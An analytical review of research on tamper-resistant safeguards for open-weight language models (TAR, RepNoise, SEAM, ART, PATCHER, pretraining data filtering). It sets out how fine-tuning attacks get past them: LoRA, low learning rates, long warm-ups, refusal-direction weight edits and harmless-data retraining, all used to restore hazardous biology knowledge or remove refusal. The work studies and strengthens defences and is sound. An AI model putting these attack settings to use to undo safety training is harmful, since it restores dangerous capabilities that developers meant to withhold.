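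Average movement ignores direction. LoRA concentrates its movement in a few directions, so a small average change could in principle have a large effect on some inputs. On the text the attacker is training on, however, LoRA's first step has less effect than the table implies. If the entries of the gradient follow a bell curve, a random set of 16 directions out of 4,096 captures about one-sixteenth of the gradient's length. Multiplying 0.07 by one-sixteenth gives about 0.0045, so LoRA's first step should lower the attacker's loss by roughly 1/220 as much as a full fine-tuning step would, as long as both steps are small enough for the loss to change linearly.

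### Whether low learning rates also succeed

If small early steps explain LoRA's success, then full fine-tuning at a learning rate near 2 × 10⁻⁶ should also do well against TAR. Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, ran two such attacks in each subject, one with no warm-up and one with a 30-step warm-up. This was the only learning rate they tested that TAR's knowledge-restriction training had not covered, so their statement that robustness varied for "some out-of-distribution LR attacks" must refer to one or both of these attacks.

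So the prediction comes out right, at least in part. Whether these attacks restored most of the biology score or only some of it is harder to say. The published averages leave room for a full recovery. If the two LoRA attacks and the two low-rate attacks had all brought the biology score back to the undefended 70.5%, the other 22 attacks would have averaged

(26 × 35.2 − 4 × 70.5) / 22 = 28.8%

TAR scored 28.1% before any attack, so on this reading the other 22 attacks achieved almost nothing. The cybersecurity results allow the same reading, since the remaining attacks would average 25.0%. The chemistry results fit less well, because four full recoveries would leave the rest averaging 23.0%, which is below chance. Some of the four attacks therefore probably failed or only partly worked on chemistry. These averages don't show that the four attacks succeeded, since many other combinations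 of scores would produce the same averages.

TAR's test of harmless fine-tuning also suggests that the learning rate may matter. The economics training ran for 800 steps at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the lowest rate in the biology training attacks. The model evidently trains normally at that rate, and the safeguard stayed in place. The test doesn't show that the low rate was the reason for this result, because economics text is also far from the material that TAR blocks. It also leaves open whether an honest user who fine-tuned at 2 × 10⁻⁵ would get a better model or a broken one.

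The result with low learning rates is also consistent with the simpler explanation that the defence fails on attacks it wasn't trained against, because the training attacks included neither low learning rates nor LoRA. The step-size account adds a reason why these two gaps would matter more than the others. It also applies to the long warm-up, which otherwise seems unrelated to LoRA.

### A low-rank change is enough

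Even with a gentle start, LoRA would have failed if restoring the safeguarded behaviour required a complicated change to every matrix. But removing refusal probably needs only a simple change. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work that removed refusal by taking a few low-rank components out of the weights. Other attacks suppress a single direction in the model's activations. Removing one direction from a matrix's output is a rank-one change, which LoRA at rank 16 can easily represent. The success of Lermen's group with LoRA in 2023 is consistent with this explanation.

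LoRA at rank 16 restored most of TAR's biology score, even though hazardous knowledge consists of thousands of separate facts and might well have needed more than a few directions. The knowledge may still have been in the released weights, in which case a low-rank change might only have had to reconnect it. Or the attack may have taught the material again, since 42 million trainable parameters are more than enough to store the answers to 1,273 multiple-choice questions. We can't determine which happened from LoRA's success alone.

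A low-rank change is enough to get past the defence, which explains why LoRA is not at a disadvantage. But full fine-tuning could have made the same change, so for LoRA to beat it, the limit on rank would have to help the attacker in some way.

LoRA might help the attacker by filtering out steps that would wreck the model. Suppose TAR's training made the loss so steep in a few directions that a full-sized step in any of them wrecks the model. Full fine-tuning moves every weight at once, so it will step in those directions whenever the gradient points that way. LoRA's 16 random directions would mostly miss them, because only about one-sixteenth of each steep direction's length lies within the set LoRA can use at first. LoRA would then be safer for the attacker even if its steps were as large as those of full fine-tuning.

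The filter idea is plausible but has less support than the step-size account. Full fine-tuning with a long warm-up has no such filter and still succeeds. A filter of random directions would also block the useful directions as thoroughly as the dangerous ones, so the attack couldn't make much progress until A had moved. Nobody has published where the steep directions in TAR's weights are or how many there are.

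### Less damage to other abilities

LoRA changes the weights in only a few directions, which may leave more of the model's other abilities intact. An attack that restored hazardous knowledge without damaging those abilities would get past any defence that relies on the attack ruining the model. TAR may partly rely on this, since attacks that leave its hazardous score low also leave its general ability low.

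Full fine-tuning can cause such damage. When Hossain and colleagues searched for the attack settings that maximised harmfulness, with no limit on lost ability, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%, not far above chance. Qwen3-8B has no tamper-resistance defence, so the collapse came from destructive settings rather than from a trap. The result doesn't show that LoRA avoids this risk, because a LoRA attack with a high enough learning rate can presumably wreck a model too.

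Wang and colleagues report that LoRA did not easily defeat SEAM, which they designed so that harmful training would destroy the model. This is evidence against the low-disturbance explanation as a general rule, because LoRA should defeat SEAM easily if it generally spares a model's other abilities. However, the evidence comes from the defence's own designers and from short attacks. The result could also be due to a difference between SEAM and TAR. SEAM makes the gradient on harmful data directly oppose the gradient on harmless data, while TAR has no term that does this. LoRA's first step is a filtered copy of that same harmful gradient, and filtering both gradients through the same 16 random directions would, on average, preserve the opposition between them.

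For TAR, low disturbance and small steps may describe the same process. If oversized early steps push the weights into a region where the model can't do anything well, they cause both the damage to general ability and the failure to recover biology knowledge. LoRA would then preserve general ability because its early steps are small, and full fine-tuning with small early steps would do the same.

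### An experiment to separate the explanations

The existing tests don't separate the effect of using LoRA from the effect of taking small steps, because every LoRA attack on TAR described in the two papers used a learning rate that makes LoRA's early steps small. Four attacks on the same released weights would separate these effects. Each would use the same biology text and batch size, run for 1,000 steps with no warm-up, and be repeated with several seeds. The learning rates for these attacks would be set using the factor of 0.07.

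| Attack | Expected result if small steps are the reason | Expected result if the limit on rank is the reason |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Unreliable | Unreliable |
| Full fine-tuning at 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | Succeeds | Unreliable |
| LoRA at 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| LoRA at 2.8 × 10⁻⁴ | Unreliable | Succeeds |

The important rows are the second and fourth. The fourth needs care because LoRA's steps grow faster at a high learning rate and would soon exceed those of full fine-tuning. A failure in that row might only mean that the rate was too high for any model, so the test should include a few intermediate rates and an undefended model for comparison.

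Recording the attacker's loss over the first 50 steps would also help. The loss curves behind Qi and colleagues' diagnosis compare full fine-tuning attacks, so they don't show whether LoRA avoids the initial spike. If LoRA succeeded despite a large spike, the step-size account would be doubtful.

Testing the low-disturbance explanation requires measuring the model's general ability at intervals during each attack. One could also add harmless text to the full fine-tuning attack to protect general ability, while keeping the steps full-sized. If that were enough to make the attack reliable, then the obstacle was damage to general ability, and the size of the steps mattered only because it caused that damage.

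TAR's designers have already trained a model that might allow a weaker test. One of the three training attacks for the refusal version of TAR used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, but the designers tested that version only against full fine-tuning, at rates from 1 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁵. If LoRA succeeds because it takes small steps, the refusal version might resist LoRA better than the biology version does. If it didn't, that would be only weak evidence against this explanation, because 64 steps at 2 × 10⁻⁶ move each weight so little that the simulated attack may not have gone far enough for the defence to learn from it.

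### LoRA against other models and defences

TAR is only one defence on one model, and TamperBench suggests that LoRA is not a stronger attack than full fine-tuning in general. Across its 21 open-weight models, Hossain and colleagues found an average harmfulness score of 0.82 after full fine-tuning on harmful data, 0.81 after LoRA, and 0.84 after the most effective form of jailbreak-tuning. All these figures are subject to TamperBench's limit on lost MMLU-Pro score. MMLU-Pro seems a fair guide to general ability, since models that lost a tenth or more on it lost as much on tests of conversation, mathematics, coding and following instructions in 79% to 89% of cases, depending on the test.

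The step-size explanation predicts this near tie. The search chose a learning rate for each method separately, so full fine-tuning did not have to take steps that were too large for it. The result also weakens the low-disturbance explanation a little, because full fine-tuning reached about the same level of harmfulness within the same limit on lost ability.

But an average over 21 models could hide a difference specific to one defence. TAR was the only one of the 21 models trained against simulated fine-tuning. If LoRA had beaten full fine-tuning by 0.2 on TAR and matched it on every other model, the two averages would differ by less than 0.01.

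LoRA also works on larger models, where its low memory use matters most to an attacker. In a smaller trial with only 64 harmful examples and 30 combinations of settings, Hossain and colleagues used it to raise Qwen3-32B's harmfulness score to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8B model in the same family. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8B counterpart. They did not run full fine-tuning on the two larger models in that trial, so the results can't be used to compare the two methods at that size. The results do show that an attacker who can't afford full fine-tuning on a 70-billion-parameter model can still make it harmful with LoRA.

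Because the weight changes LoRA can make are a subset of those full fine-tuning can make, defending only against LoRA is not enough either. Even a defence that blocked every change of rank 16 would leave all higher-rank changes open to full fine-tuning and to LoRA at a higher rank, which needs only some extra memory.

In practice, designers struggle with the much easier problem of getting a defence tuned on one LoRA attack to withstand another. Hossain and colleagues tried this with Booster and a second team's implementation of TAR, on three models of about eight billion parameters. They first weakened the LoRA attack to at most 64 steps, with only 2% of its training data harmful, and found its best settings against each undefended model. They then searched for the defence settings that best resisted that attack. Finally, they searched again for the best settings for both the weakened and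 full-strength attacks, this time against the tuned defence.

Tuning the defences sometimes helped a lot against the weakened attack. With Booster, it lowered the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. With TAR, it lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The tuned defences also reduced general ability less than the default ones in five of six cases. But against the full-strength LoRA attack, which differed from the weakened one only in its length and share of harmful data, the harmfulness score was at least 0.82 for every version of both defences, tuned or not.

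## Whether the capability is removed or only made harder to reach

TAR and SEAM make retraining harder, but attackers can get round them by taking smaller steps, using LoRA or not training at all. A more durable safeguard might be a model that never had the dangerous knowledge. The attacker would then have to find the material and teach it to the model, whatever the learning rate. EleutherAI, a research group that trains and releases open models, makes this case in its blog post *Deep Ignorance*, arguing that the best-known safeguards only suppress knowledge, that the many successful jailbreaks show how fragile suppression is, and that suppression can plausibly work only where the developer controls access to the model.

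### Training on unrelated data

Qi and colleagues propose testing whether a defence has removed an ability or only hidden it by training the model on data that contains nothing about the subject. This training should not restore the ability if the model has lost the knowledge behind it, so if the ability comes back, the knowledge was probably in the weights all along. If the ability does not come back, the knowledge may still be there but well hidden.

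TAR failed this test. Qi's group fine-tuned the newer biology release on TAR's retain set for 1,000 steps, using the 100-step warm-up that had worked on the forget set. The model recovered most of its WMDP biology score with both the designers' code and the group's own.

TAR's retain set may have included some biology text, which weakens this result. If the attack used the version from before that text was removed, the model could have learned some of the recovered knowledge from it instead of regaining what it already had.

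The RepNoise result is stronger evidence that the capability remained, because the attack used so little data. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the RepNoise model on 100 harmless examples in each of two experiments. One set gave harmless answers in an altered persona and tone, and the other consisted of ordinary questions and answers from Alpaca. In both cases the model largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. A hundred harmless examples can't teach a model the contents of 14 categories of harm, so RepNoise must have left most of that information in place, although its designers meant to destroy it.

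### A change of prompt format

Switching to Llama-3's chat format, without any training, raised the first TAR release's WMDP biology score from chance to above 45%. The standard WMDP procedure only checks which of the letters A, B, C and D the model rates most likely as its next token. In the chat format, the model mostly replied in sentences that didn't begin with a letter, so Qi's group had the full replies read to find which option each one chose. The model no longer tended to put the right letter first, but it still had much of the knowledge.

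The second release stayed near chance in both formats, but this is weak evidence that the knowledge was gone, since its score recovered after training on the retain set. The low score could also come from general incoherence about biology. To measure this incoherence, Qi and colleagues asked each model 100 harmless questions, such as "What is microbiology?", and calculated the perplexity of the answers, a measure of how poorly another language model (here GPT-2) predicts the text. The average was 3.8 for the undefended model, 5.0 for the first release and 16.4 for the second.

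### Filtering the pretraining data

Unlearning tries to remove knowledge that a model already has. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to stop models from acquiring such knowledge. They removed text related to biological threats from the pretraining data, the huge text collection a language model first learns from, and trained models from scratch on the rest.

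The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model extracted from the biology papers in the WMDP forget set. A document that contains at least two of the terms goes on to the second stage, where a small classifier judges whether the text as a whole is about the unwanted subject. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of the terms and need no further check, so filtering takes less than 1% of the computation used to train the model.

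The "strong" version of the filter discarded every document the term list flagged, without using the classifier. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.36% in a shorter final phase that used more scientific text. In one test, the list caught 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but 56% of the documents it flagged were harmless. The "weak" version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96% of documents.

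Each model has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training at that point because the unfiltered model had scored above 50% on the WMDP biology questions, so there was a capability for filtering to prevent. They found no overall loss of ability outside biology from filtering.

WMDP scores are a poor guide to knowledge at this level. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right, and three larger language models scored between 50% and 55% when given the answer options without the questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore separated out the 868 questions that those models could not answer correctly from the options alone.

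| Model | All 1,273 questions | 405 guessable questions | 868 harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

On the harder questions, filtering roughly halved the model's margin over chance, from 18 points to 9 or 10. O'Brien and colleagues also used a version that presents each answer option separately and compares the probabilities the model assigns to them. The filtered models scored at chance on that version. The remaining margin in the table could therefore come from skill at multiple-choice tests or from related biology that the filter let through.

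### What the filtered models withstood

O'Brien and colleagues attacked these models by fine-tuning them on the forget set itself, 24,453 papers, for two complete passes. This took about 10,000 steps, 305 million tokens and some 17 hours on two high-end processors. The attack had twenty times as many steps as the 500-step tests of TAR, but used only five times as many samples of text because its batches were a quarter of the size.

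O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models resisted this attack better than any other safeguard in the study, by more than a factor of ten. The other safeguards were representation rerouting, which the paper calls circuit breaking, and rerouting combined with latent adversarial training. They left out TAR because its training is compute-intensive and delicate, so they did not directly compare filtering with a defence trained against simulated fine-tuning.

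Two of the four runs against each model used LoRA and two used full fine-tuning, but the published curves show only the average of all four, with a band of one standard deviation around it. If both LoRA runs had finished d points above both full fine-tuning runs, the average would understate LoRA's success by d/2, and the top of the band would lie roughly at the LoRA result. A large advantage for LoRA would therefore widen the band, but a reader could not tell which method had caused it. All four runs also used the same learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵, so although the test was long, it covered a narrow range of attacks.

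The filtered models also passed a version of the test that TAR and RepNoise had failed. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia text for about as long, their biology scores did not change, but the same harmless training quickly undid representation rerouting. This comparison is the best evidence that filtering does something different from unlearning, because it tests both on the same model with the same data.

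Stephen Casper said in the University of Oxford's announcement of the study that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That goes further than the evidence. A model that can read scientific papers has a basis for learning from more of them, and the paper says that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms.

A rising WMDP score is hard to interpret, as a failed experiment in the same paper shows. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the forget set so that its biology was wrong, expecting that training on false information would protect the model further. Instead, fine-tuning the filtered models on the false documents often raised their WMDP scores. The researchers suspect that the biology-like text made the models better at exploiting patterns in the questions. If so, some of the apparent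 recovery after any attack on these models may not be dangerous knowledge either.

### Facts in the prompt and willingness to help

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when somebody supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set and tested filtered models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The models answered well when they had the abstract. An attacker could supply the missing information by connecting the model to a search tool.

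O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person with a search tool could look up the facts without the model, so the model would add little. This seems right for single facts like those in the test. The argument is less reassuring if the hard part is combining information from many documents, which the test did not measure.

Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model made it fail these questions even with the answer in the prompt, so filtering and rerouting cover different weaknesses. But every combination of defences failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

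Filtering also seems to work only on knowledge. Two other groups filtered out toxic or generally harmful text, and after safety training their models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested variants of one group's model and found no consistent gain in resistance to fine-tuning. They suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, so removing those documents removes the facts, whereas a tendency such as rudeness or compliance needs no precise knowledge. If this guess is right, and it fits the results, filtering can't protect refusal, because every useful model has to learn to comply with requests.

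### Why missing information guarantees nothing by itself

In the theoretical paper *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenge the inference that a model is hard to retrain because information has been removed from it. Domenic Rosati, the lead author, had also led the work on RepNoise, which relied on that inference. The 2026 paper examines whether measuring how much information a released model contains could ever prove that recovery will be slow.

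They define recovery time, τ(θ; A), as the number of updates that attack A needs to bring the loss on the harmful task down to a chosen threshold, starting from released weights θ. A certificate takes some measurement γ of the release and turns it into a minimum number of updates, B, such that

B(γ(θ)) ≤ τ(θ; A) for every attack A in the class 𝒜

The certificate is attack-relative if 𝒜 contains only one attack, and robust if 𝒜 contains more than one and the bound holds for all of them. "Attack-relative" also has a broader sense that covers any proof limited to a stated class of attacks, and this includes robust certificates.

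They examine mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another and is zero when the two are independent. For filtering, the two things are the finished weights and the particular harmful documents the developer might have included. For unlearning, they are the correct answer and the model's internal representation of an input.

The argument starts from the fact that the same model can be written in many equivalent forms. Suppose a model multiplies its input by two weights in turn, u and v, so that only the product uv affects its output. The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical models, and mutual information can't distinguish them. But one small step of gradient descent changes the product by approximately

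−η L′ (u² + v²)

where L′ is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. The bracket equals 2 for the first pair and 100.01 for the second, so the second form learns about fifty times faster at the same learning rate. A certificate based on mutual information alone has to give both forms the same number, and it can only be true of both if that number is no higher than the recovery time of the faster one.

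Rosati and colleagues give an example of a model that has no information about the correct answer but can be retrained in one step. The input X is +1 or −1, the correct answer is X itself, and the model outputs aX with a = 0. Its output is always zero, so it contains no information about the answer. The loss is ½(a − 1)², whose gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step with a learning rate of 1 sets a to 1 and makes every output correct. The same can happen after complete filtering if training on safe data adjusts other weights but not a. A bound that relies only on zero information therefore cannot guarantee that retraining takes more than one update.

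The proof depends on the certificate having to hold for every model in a class that includes this example, and against attacks that include plain gradient descent. It also counts only the updates, not the work of rewriting the weights beforehand. The example is the easiest possible learning problem, because the input is already the answer. The theorem therefore does not establish how fast a real filtered model recovers, and a certificate that also measured how the model responds to training could still succeed.

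The mutual information in the filtering case measures only whether the weights depend on one particular sample of harmful documents. It could be zero even if the model had learned a great deal about the subject from harmless textbooks.

Retained information does not guarantee fast recovery either. In another of the paper's examples, a model with one weight trains once on a harmful example, whose label is +1 or −1, and then on k harmless examples that pull the weight back towards zero. The weight ends at η(1 − η)ᵏ times the label, which is about ±0.0005 when η = 0.1 and k = 50. The weight's sign still reveals the label exactly, so no information is lost, but gradient descent starting from 0.0005 is hardly any faster than from zero. The unrelated-data test therefore checks only whether knowledge is present, not whether an attacker can quickly train it back.

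### The argument applied to the filtered models

Rosati and colleagues then rewrote some of the attention weights of O'Brien's strongly filtered and unfiltered models in equivalent forms, which takes one pass over those weights and no training. They fine-tuned each version with plain gradient descent for 293 steps on 1,172 WMDP biology questions, and kept 100 other questions for testing. The table gives averages over three random seeds.

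| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the 100 test questions | Median steps to 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |

The second row shows most clearly why slow recovery in the filtering results is not, by itself, evidence that a model lacks the knowledge. The unfiltered model had seen all the biology text, yet after a harmless-looking rewrite it learned more slowly than the filtered one.

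Early in the paper, Rosati and colleagues conclude that O'Brien's resistance results are "simply artifacts of the parameterization chosen to represent the model". Their experiment doesn't support so broad a claim, because they sped up learning only in the filtered model. A fair comparison would use the fastest form of each model, and if the unfiltered model also learns faster when rewritten, filtering might keep its advantage. The faster filtered model also closed only about three-fifths of the gap on the test questions, and the test was small enough for chance to shift any of these scores by about 5 points.

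It is also uncertain what the models learned. The attack trained them on multiple-choice questions, while O'Brien's attack used scientific papers. The faster filtered model scored 54.0%, within the range that larger models reached on the full benchmark without reading the questions. The model may therefore have learned how WMDP's wrong answers tend to look.

Two experiments on much smaller models test the theory more cleanly. In one, Rosati and colleagues attached a new output section to a frozen language model with 160 million weights and set one of the section's layers to zero, so that its output carried no information about the topic of a news article. A typical attack needed one update to sort articles into four topics with 70% accuracy. When they shrank the fixed weights feeding that layer to 2% of their size, the attack needed 306 updates, and at 1.5% it didn't succeed within 500. But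 the attacker could restore the original speed exactly by raising the learning rate, so this kind of barrier works only against someone who doesn't adjust it.

In the other, they trained BERT-tiny to forget two of four news categories. The model then took an average of 252 steps to relearn them, but an equivalent rewrite cut this from 280 steps to 25 in the one run where they tried it. A copy of BERT-tiny that had never studied the news categories learned them in about 75 steps, while a model with random weights took more than 1,000. General language training was evidently enough to make the categories easy to learn, and unlearning them gave more protection than never having learned them. The comparison is rough because the untaught copy also did poorly on the two categories it was supposed to know.

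### What this leaves of the case for filtering

Rosati and colleagues make a narrower claim in their discussion than in their introduction. They describe their result as a limit on certification and accept that filtering may still slow an attack. On that reading, O'Brien's 10,000-step result measures what one recipe achieved with two training methods, and a developer can't treat it as a guarantee just because the data was missing. To settle how much of the resistance comes from the missing data, researchers would need to run the same long attack on both models, using the best settings and the fastest equivalent form found separately for each.

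Filtering still has an advantage, because an attacker needs relevant material to undo it. Training on harmless text restored the abilities that TAR and RepNoise were supposed to have removed, but did not restore them in the filtered models. O'Brien and colleagues think that getting good material could become the main obstacle, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. They also say that nobody knows how much effort a truly dangerous dataset would take to build, or how well training on one would work.

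The advantage also depends on the filter catching enough, and results outside this one study are mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering has worked when developers removed text on a whole field of science or engineering, but not when they targeted a narrower scientific topic. One attempt with OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective, and model developers publish too little about their filters to explain why. Larger models may need stricter filtering, because they learn more from each document the filter misses and may be able to piece together a missing fact from harmless ones. Filtering may be of little use in cybersecurity, since much of the text that teaches a model to attack a system also teaches it to defend one.

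## Whether training on more attacks can close the gap

Filtering has to happen before pretraining and can't protect refusal, so a developer with a finished model still needs a defence like TAR. Supporters of such defences propose to fix the failures by adding each new attack that works to the training attacks and training again. Software companies fix security holes in much the same way, but the developer of an open-weight model can only protect the next release.

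### Patching TAR

Early versions of TAR failed against an attack that trained on hazardous text and harmless text in turn, so Tamirisa and colleagues added a two-stage attack to the training set. They compared TAR's WMDP biology scores with and without this addition. The last row of the table is calculated from the other two.

| Test attacks | Score without the patch | Score with the patch |
|---|---|---|
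| The two two-stage attacks | 58.7% | 29.7% |
| All 26 attacks | 44.9% | 35.2% |
| The 24 other attacks | 43.8% | 35.7% |

The last row is the most encouraging for defenders. The average over all 26 attacks includes the two that the patch was meant to stop, but the other 24 also became about 8 points less successful. The two-stage attack used in training was also much shorter than the one in the tests and used the two kinds of text in the opposite order.

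Tamirisa and colleagues cite this experiment as a reason to expect that future work could easily fix TAR's weakness to LoRA and to some learning rates. One patch is weak evidence for that, because the two-stage attack used the same optimiser, learning rates and full fine-tuning as the other training attacks and changed only the order of the data. The comparison also gives no figures for general ability, so it's unclear how the patch affected it.

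### A patch for weight editing

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tries a similar fix for attacks that edit the weights to suppress refusal. At every training step, its method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), simulates the edit on each layer in turn and picks the layer where the edit helps an attacker most. It then adjusts the original weights so that the edited model is worse at producing harmful answers. A second loss term preserves the model's performance on other examples.

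On a one-billion-parameter Gemma model, ART cut the success rate of weight editing from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to existing defences also lowered the rate, from 80% to 64% for SEAM and from 76% to 55% for TAR. The next table gives success rates on BeaverTails for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Attack | Undefended | TAR | ART | TAR and ART |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 76.6% | 50.4% | 76.8% | 43.0% |
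| Weight editing | 99.0% | 83.0% | 65.0% | 67.0% |

ART had no effect on fine-tuning attacks, which it doesn't simulate. The combined defence did about as well against each attack as the better of its two parts, so one model can hold defences against different attacks. But both attacks still often worked. The edit succeeded two times in three, even though ART trains the model against nearly the same edit. The gap therefore includes known, simple attacks as well as ones nobody has thought of.

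The 83% for TAR is also surprising, because the figure was 26% in another experiment in the same paper with the same base model and benchmark. The two experiments used separately prepared models, so TAR's partial resistance to weight editing seems to depend on training details that nobody chose for that purpose.

### Training on LoRA or on full fine-tuning

TAR trained only against full fine-tuning attacks and proved weak against LoRA, probably because LoRA's early steps are so small. There is also some evidence of the reverse. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) argues that most defences applied before release were designed for parameter-efficient fine-tuning and fall short against full fine-tuning. It counts AntiDote among them. AntiDote trains a model to withstand harmful LoRA weights generated by a second network.

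The paper's main comparison leaves out AntiDote but includes two other defences from the group, Booster and Vaccine. Vaccine trains a model to tolerate disturbances to its activations. The comparison also includes the paper's own defence, PATCHER, which trains against long full fine-tuning attacks. The table shows how often harmful requests from AdvBench succeeded after full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-1.5B on three harmful datasets. The baseline had only ordinary supervised fine-tuning before the attack.

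| Attacker's data | Baseline | Vaccine | Booster | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 56.0% | 72.6% | 57.4% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 70.4% | 78.5% | 68.2% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
| Toxic-DPO | 76.1% | 84.5% | 77.7% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

Booster did about as well as the baseline, Vaccine did worse, and TAR did worst of all, even though full fine-tuning is the attack it trains against. These TAR models came from another team and used a much smaller base model, so the result mostly suggests that TAR is hard to transfer to a new setting.

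PATCHER is a real improvement in the first two rows, but its advantage nearly disappears in the third. According to the abstract, it reduces attack success by 67.5%, 53.4% and 54.8% on three benchmarks, but all three figures come from attacks with BeaverTails data. With Toxic-DPO data, the corresponding reduction on AdvBench is about 6%.

None of these defences trains on LoRA and full fine-tuning together, so they don't show whether one model could learn to resist both. Adding LoRA to TAR's training attacks may be harder than its designers expect. At a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, 64 steps of LoRA move a typical weight at most about a ninth as far as 64 steps of full fine-tuning. A simulated LoRA attack of that length might end before it had recovered anything, and training against it would then do little to improve the defence. The simulated LoRA attacks would probably have to be longer to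 be useful.

### What a low average loss guarantees

Suppose patching continued until the training set contained a hundred attacks. TAR would still minimise the average loss over them, which can hide a complete failure just as an average over test attacks can. Let each attack's loss run from 0, where the defence holds completely, to 1, where it fails completely. If there are N equally likely attacks and their average loss is m, then all that follows about the worst one is

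worst loss ≤ N × m

or 1, if that is smaller. With six attacks, an average of 0.17 is compatible with one complete failure. With a hundred attacks, so is an average of 0.01. Adding attacks therefore makes a low average less reassuring about any particular attack.

A designer can fix this part of the problem by minimising the largest loss instead:

min over θ of max over δ in S of L(θ + δ)

Here δ is the change an attack makes to the weights, and S is the set of changes the defender considers. This is the classic form of adversarial training, which researchers developed for image classifiers, where S usually contains only slight changes to an image. But a fine-tuning attacker can change the weights by any amount that leaves the model useful. The defender also can't compute the maximum exactly, so they use the best attack found in a short search.

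Neither the average nor the maximum over the training attacks bounds the result of an unseen attack without a further assumption. A natural assumption is that attacks ending at nearby weights have similar results, which would explain why TAR's patch helped against other attacks. But this assumption is weakest where small changes in the weights change the loss sharply, and TAR seems to rely on such regions.

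The number of possible attacks also grows quickly, because the attacker's choices multiply. Take five datasets, four optimisers, six learning rates, four schedules, three batch sizes, four lengths, and either full fine-tuning or LoRA at one of four ranks:

5 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 28,800 combinations

TAR makes 750 training updates for biology. With one simulated run per update, it could try fewer than 3% of these combinations, once each. A defender doesn't need to cover them all, since many would behave alike, and TAR withstood batch sizes it never trained on. But it is hard to know in advance which differences matter. A longer warm-up, which sounds like a minor change, defeated TAR in 1,000-step attacks.

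A defence may fail even at a learning rate between two that it was trained on. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, attacked ten earlier defences at several learning rates and report that none withstood them all. TAR's designers had trained on rates of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 4 × 10⁻⁵. The paper's TAR model, built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, resisted for 510 steps at 10⁻⁶, but at 3 × 10⁻⁵ it passed 60% on the biology questions after about 66 steps, compared with 10 for an undefended model.

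That result conflicts with TAR's own tests, in which the defence usually lasted 500 steps, but the two aren't directly comparable. The undefended model started at 48% in this experiment, while TAR's tests used a different base model, which scored about 70% without the defence.

### Why long simulations cost so much

An attacker pays for one attack, or perhaps a few dozen. A defender who uses TAR pays for a new simulated attack at every update:

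750 updates × 64 steps = 48,000 attack steps

TAR's training simulates 48,000 attack steps in total, as many as 96 separate 500-step attacks. Simulating 1,000-step attacks instead would take 750,000 steps. Scoring the attacked copy at every fourth step adds roughly a quarter more compute, if scoring takes about as much compute as an attack step. Each simulated attack also needs memory for its own fresh optimiser. Tamirisa and colleagues had to move the state of TAR's main optimiser off the GPUs to make room.

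TAR samples from a list of training attacks, so adding more kinds of attack needn't increase the total compute. But each kind would then be used in fewer updates, falling from about 125 with six attacks to 12 or 13 with sixty. Keeping it at 125 with sixty attacks would take ten times as many updates in total.

PATCHER reduces the cost by reusing its simulated attacks. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for T steps and records the total change in the weights, δ, which the paper calls an attack vector. It then makes k updates to the original model, using the same δ each time, to minimise

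α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

L is the loss on safe answers, and α balances safety after the attack against safety before it. Each update now takes about 1 + T/k steps instead of 1 + T. With T at 1,000 and k at 100, that would be 11 steps instead of 1,001. But δ goes out of date as the model changes, because a new attack on the updated weights would take a different path.

The paper gives a theoretical reason to prefer long simulations. Let σ be the relative error in the gradient that the defender uses. When σ is below 1, a small enough update is sure to reduce the loss after the attack. For a small learning rate η, ignoring terms of order η², the paper proves that

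σ ≤ η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)]

T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks. M₋ and M₊ measure how quickly the gradients of the attacker's loss and the safe-answer loss can change, and G limits the size of the attacker's gradient relative to the safe-answer gradient. Simulating longer attacks shrinks the second term to zero. The first term remains and grows with the length of the real attack, so for a long enough attack the bound exceeds 1 and no longer guarantees any improvement.

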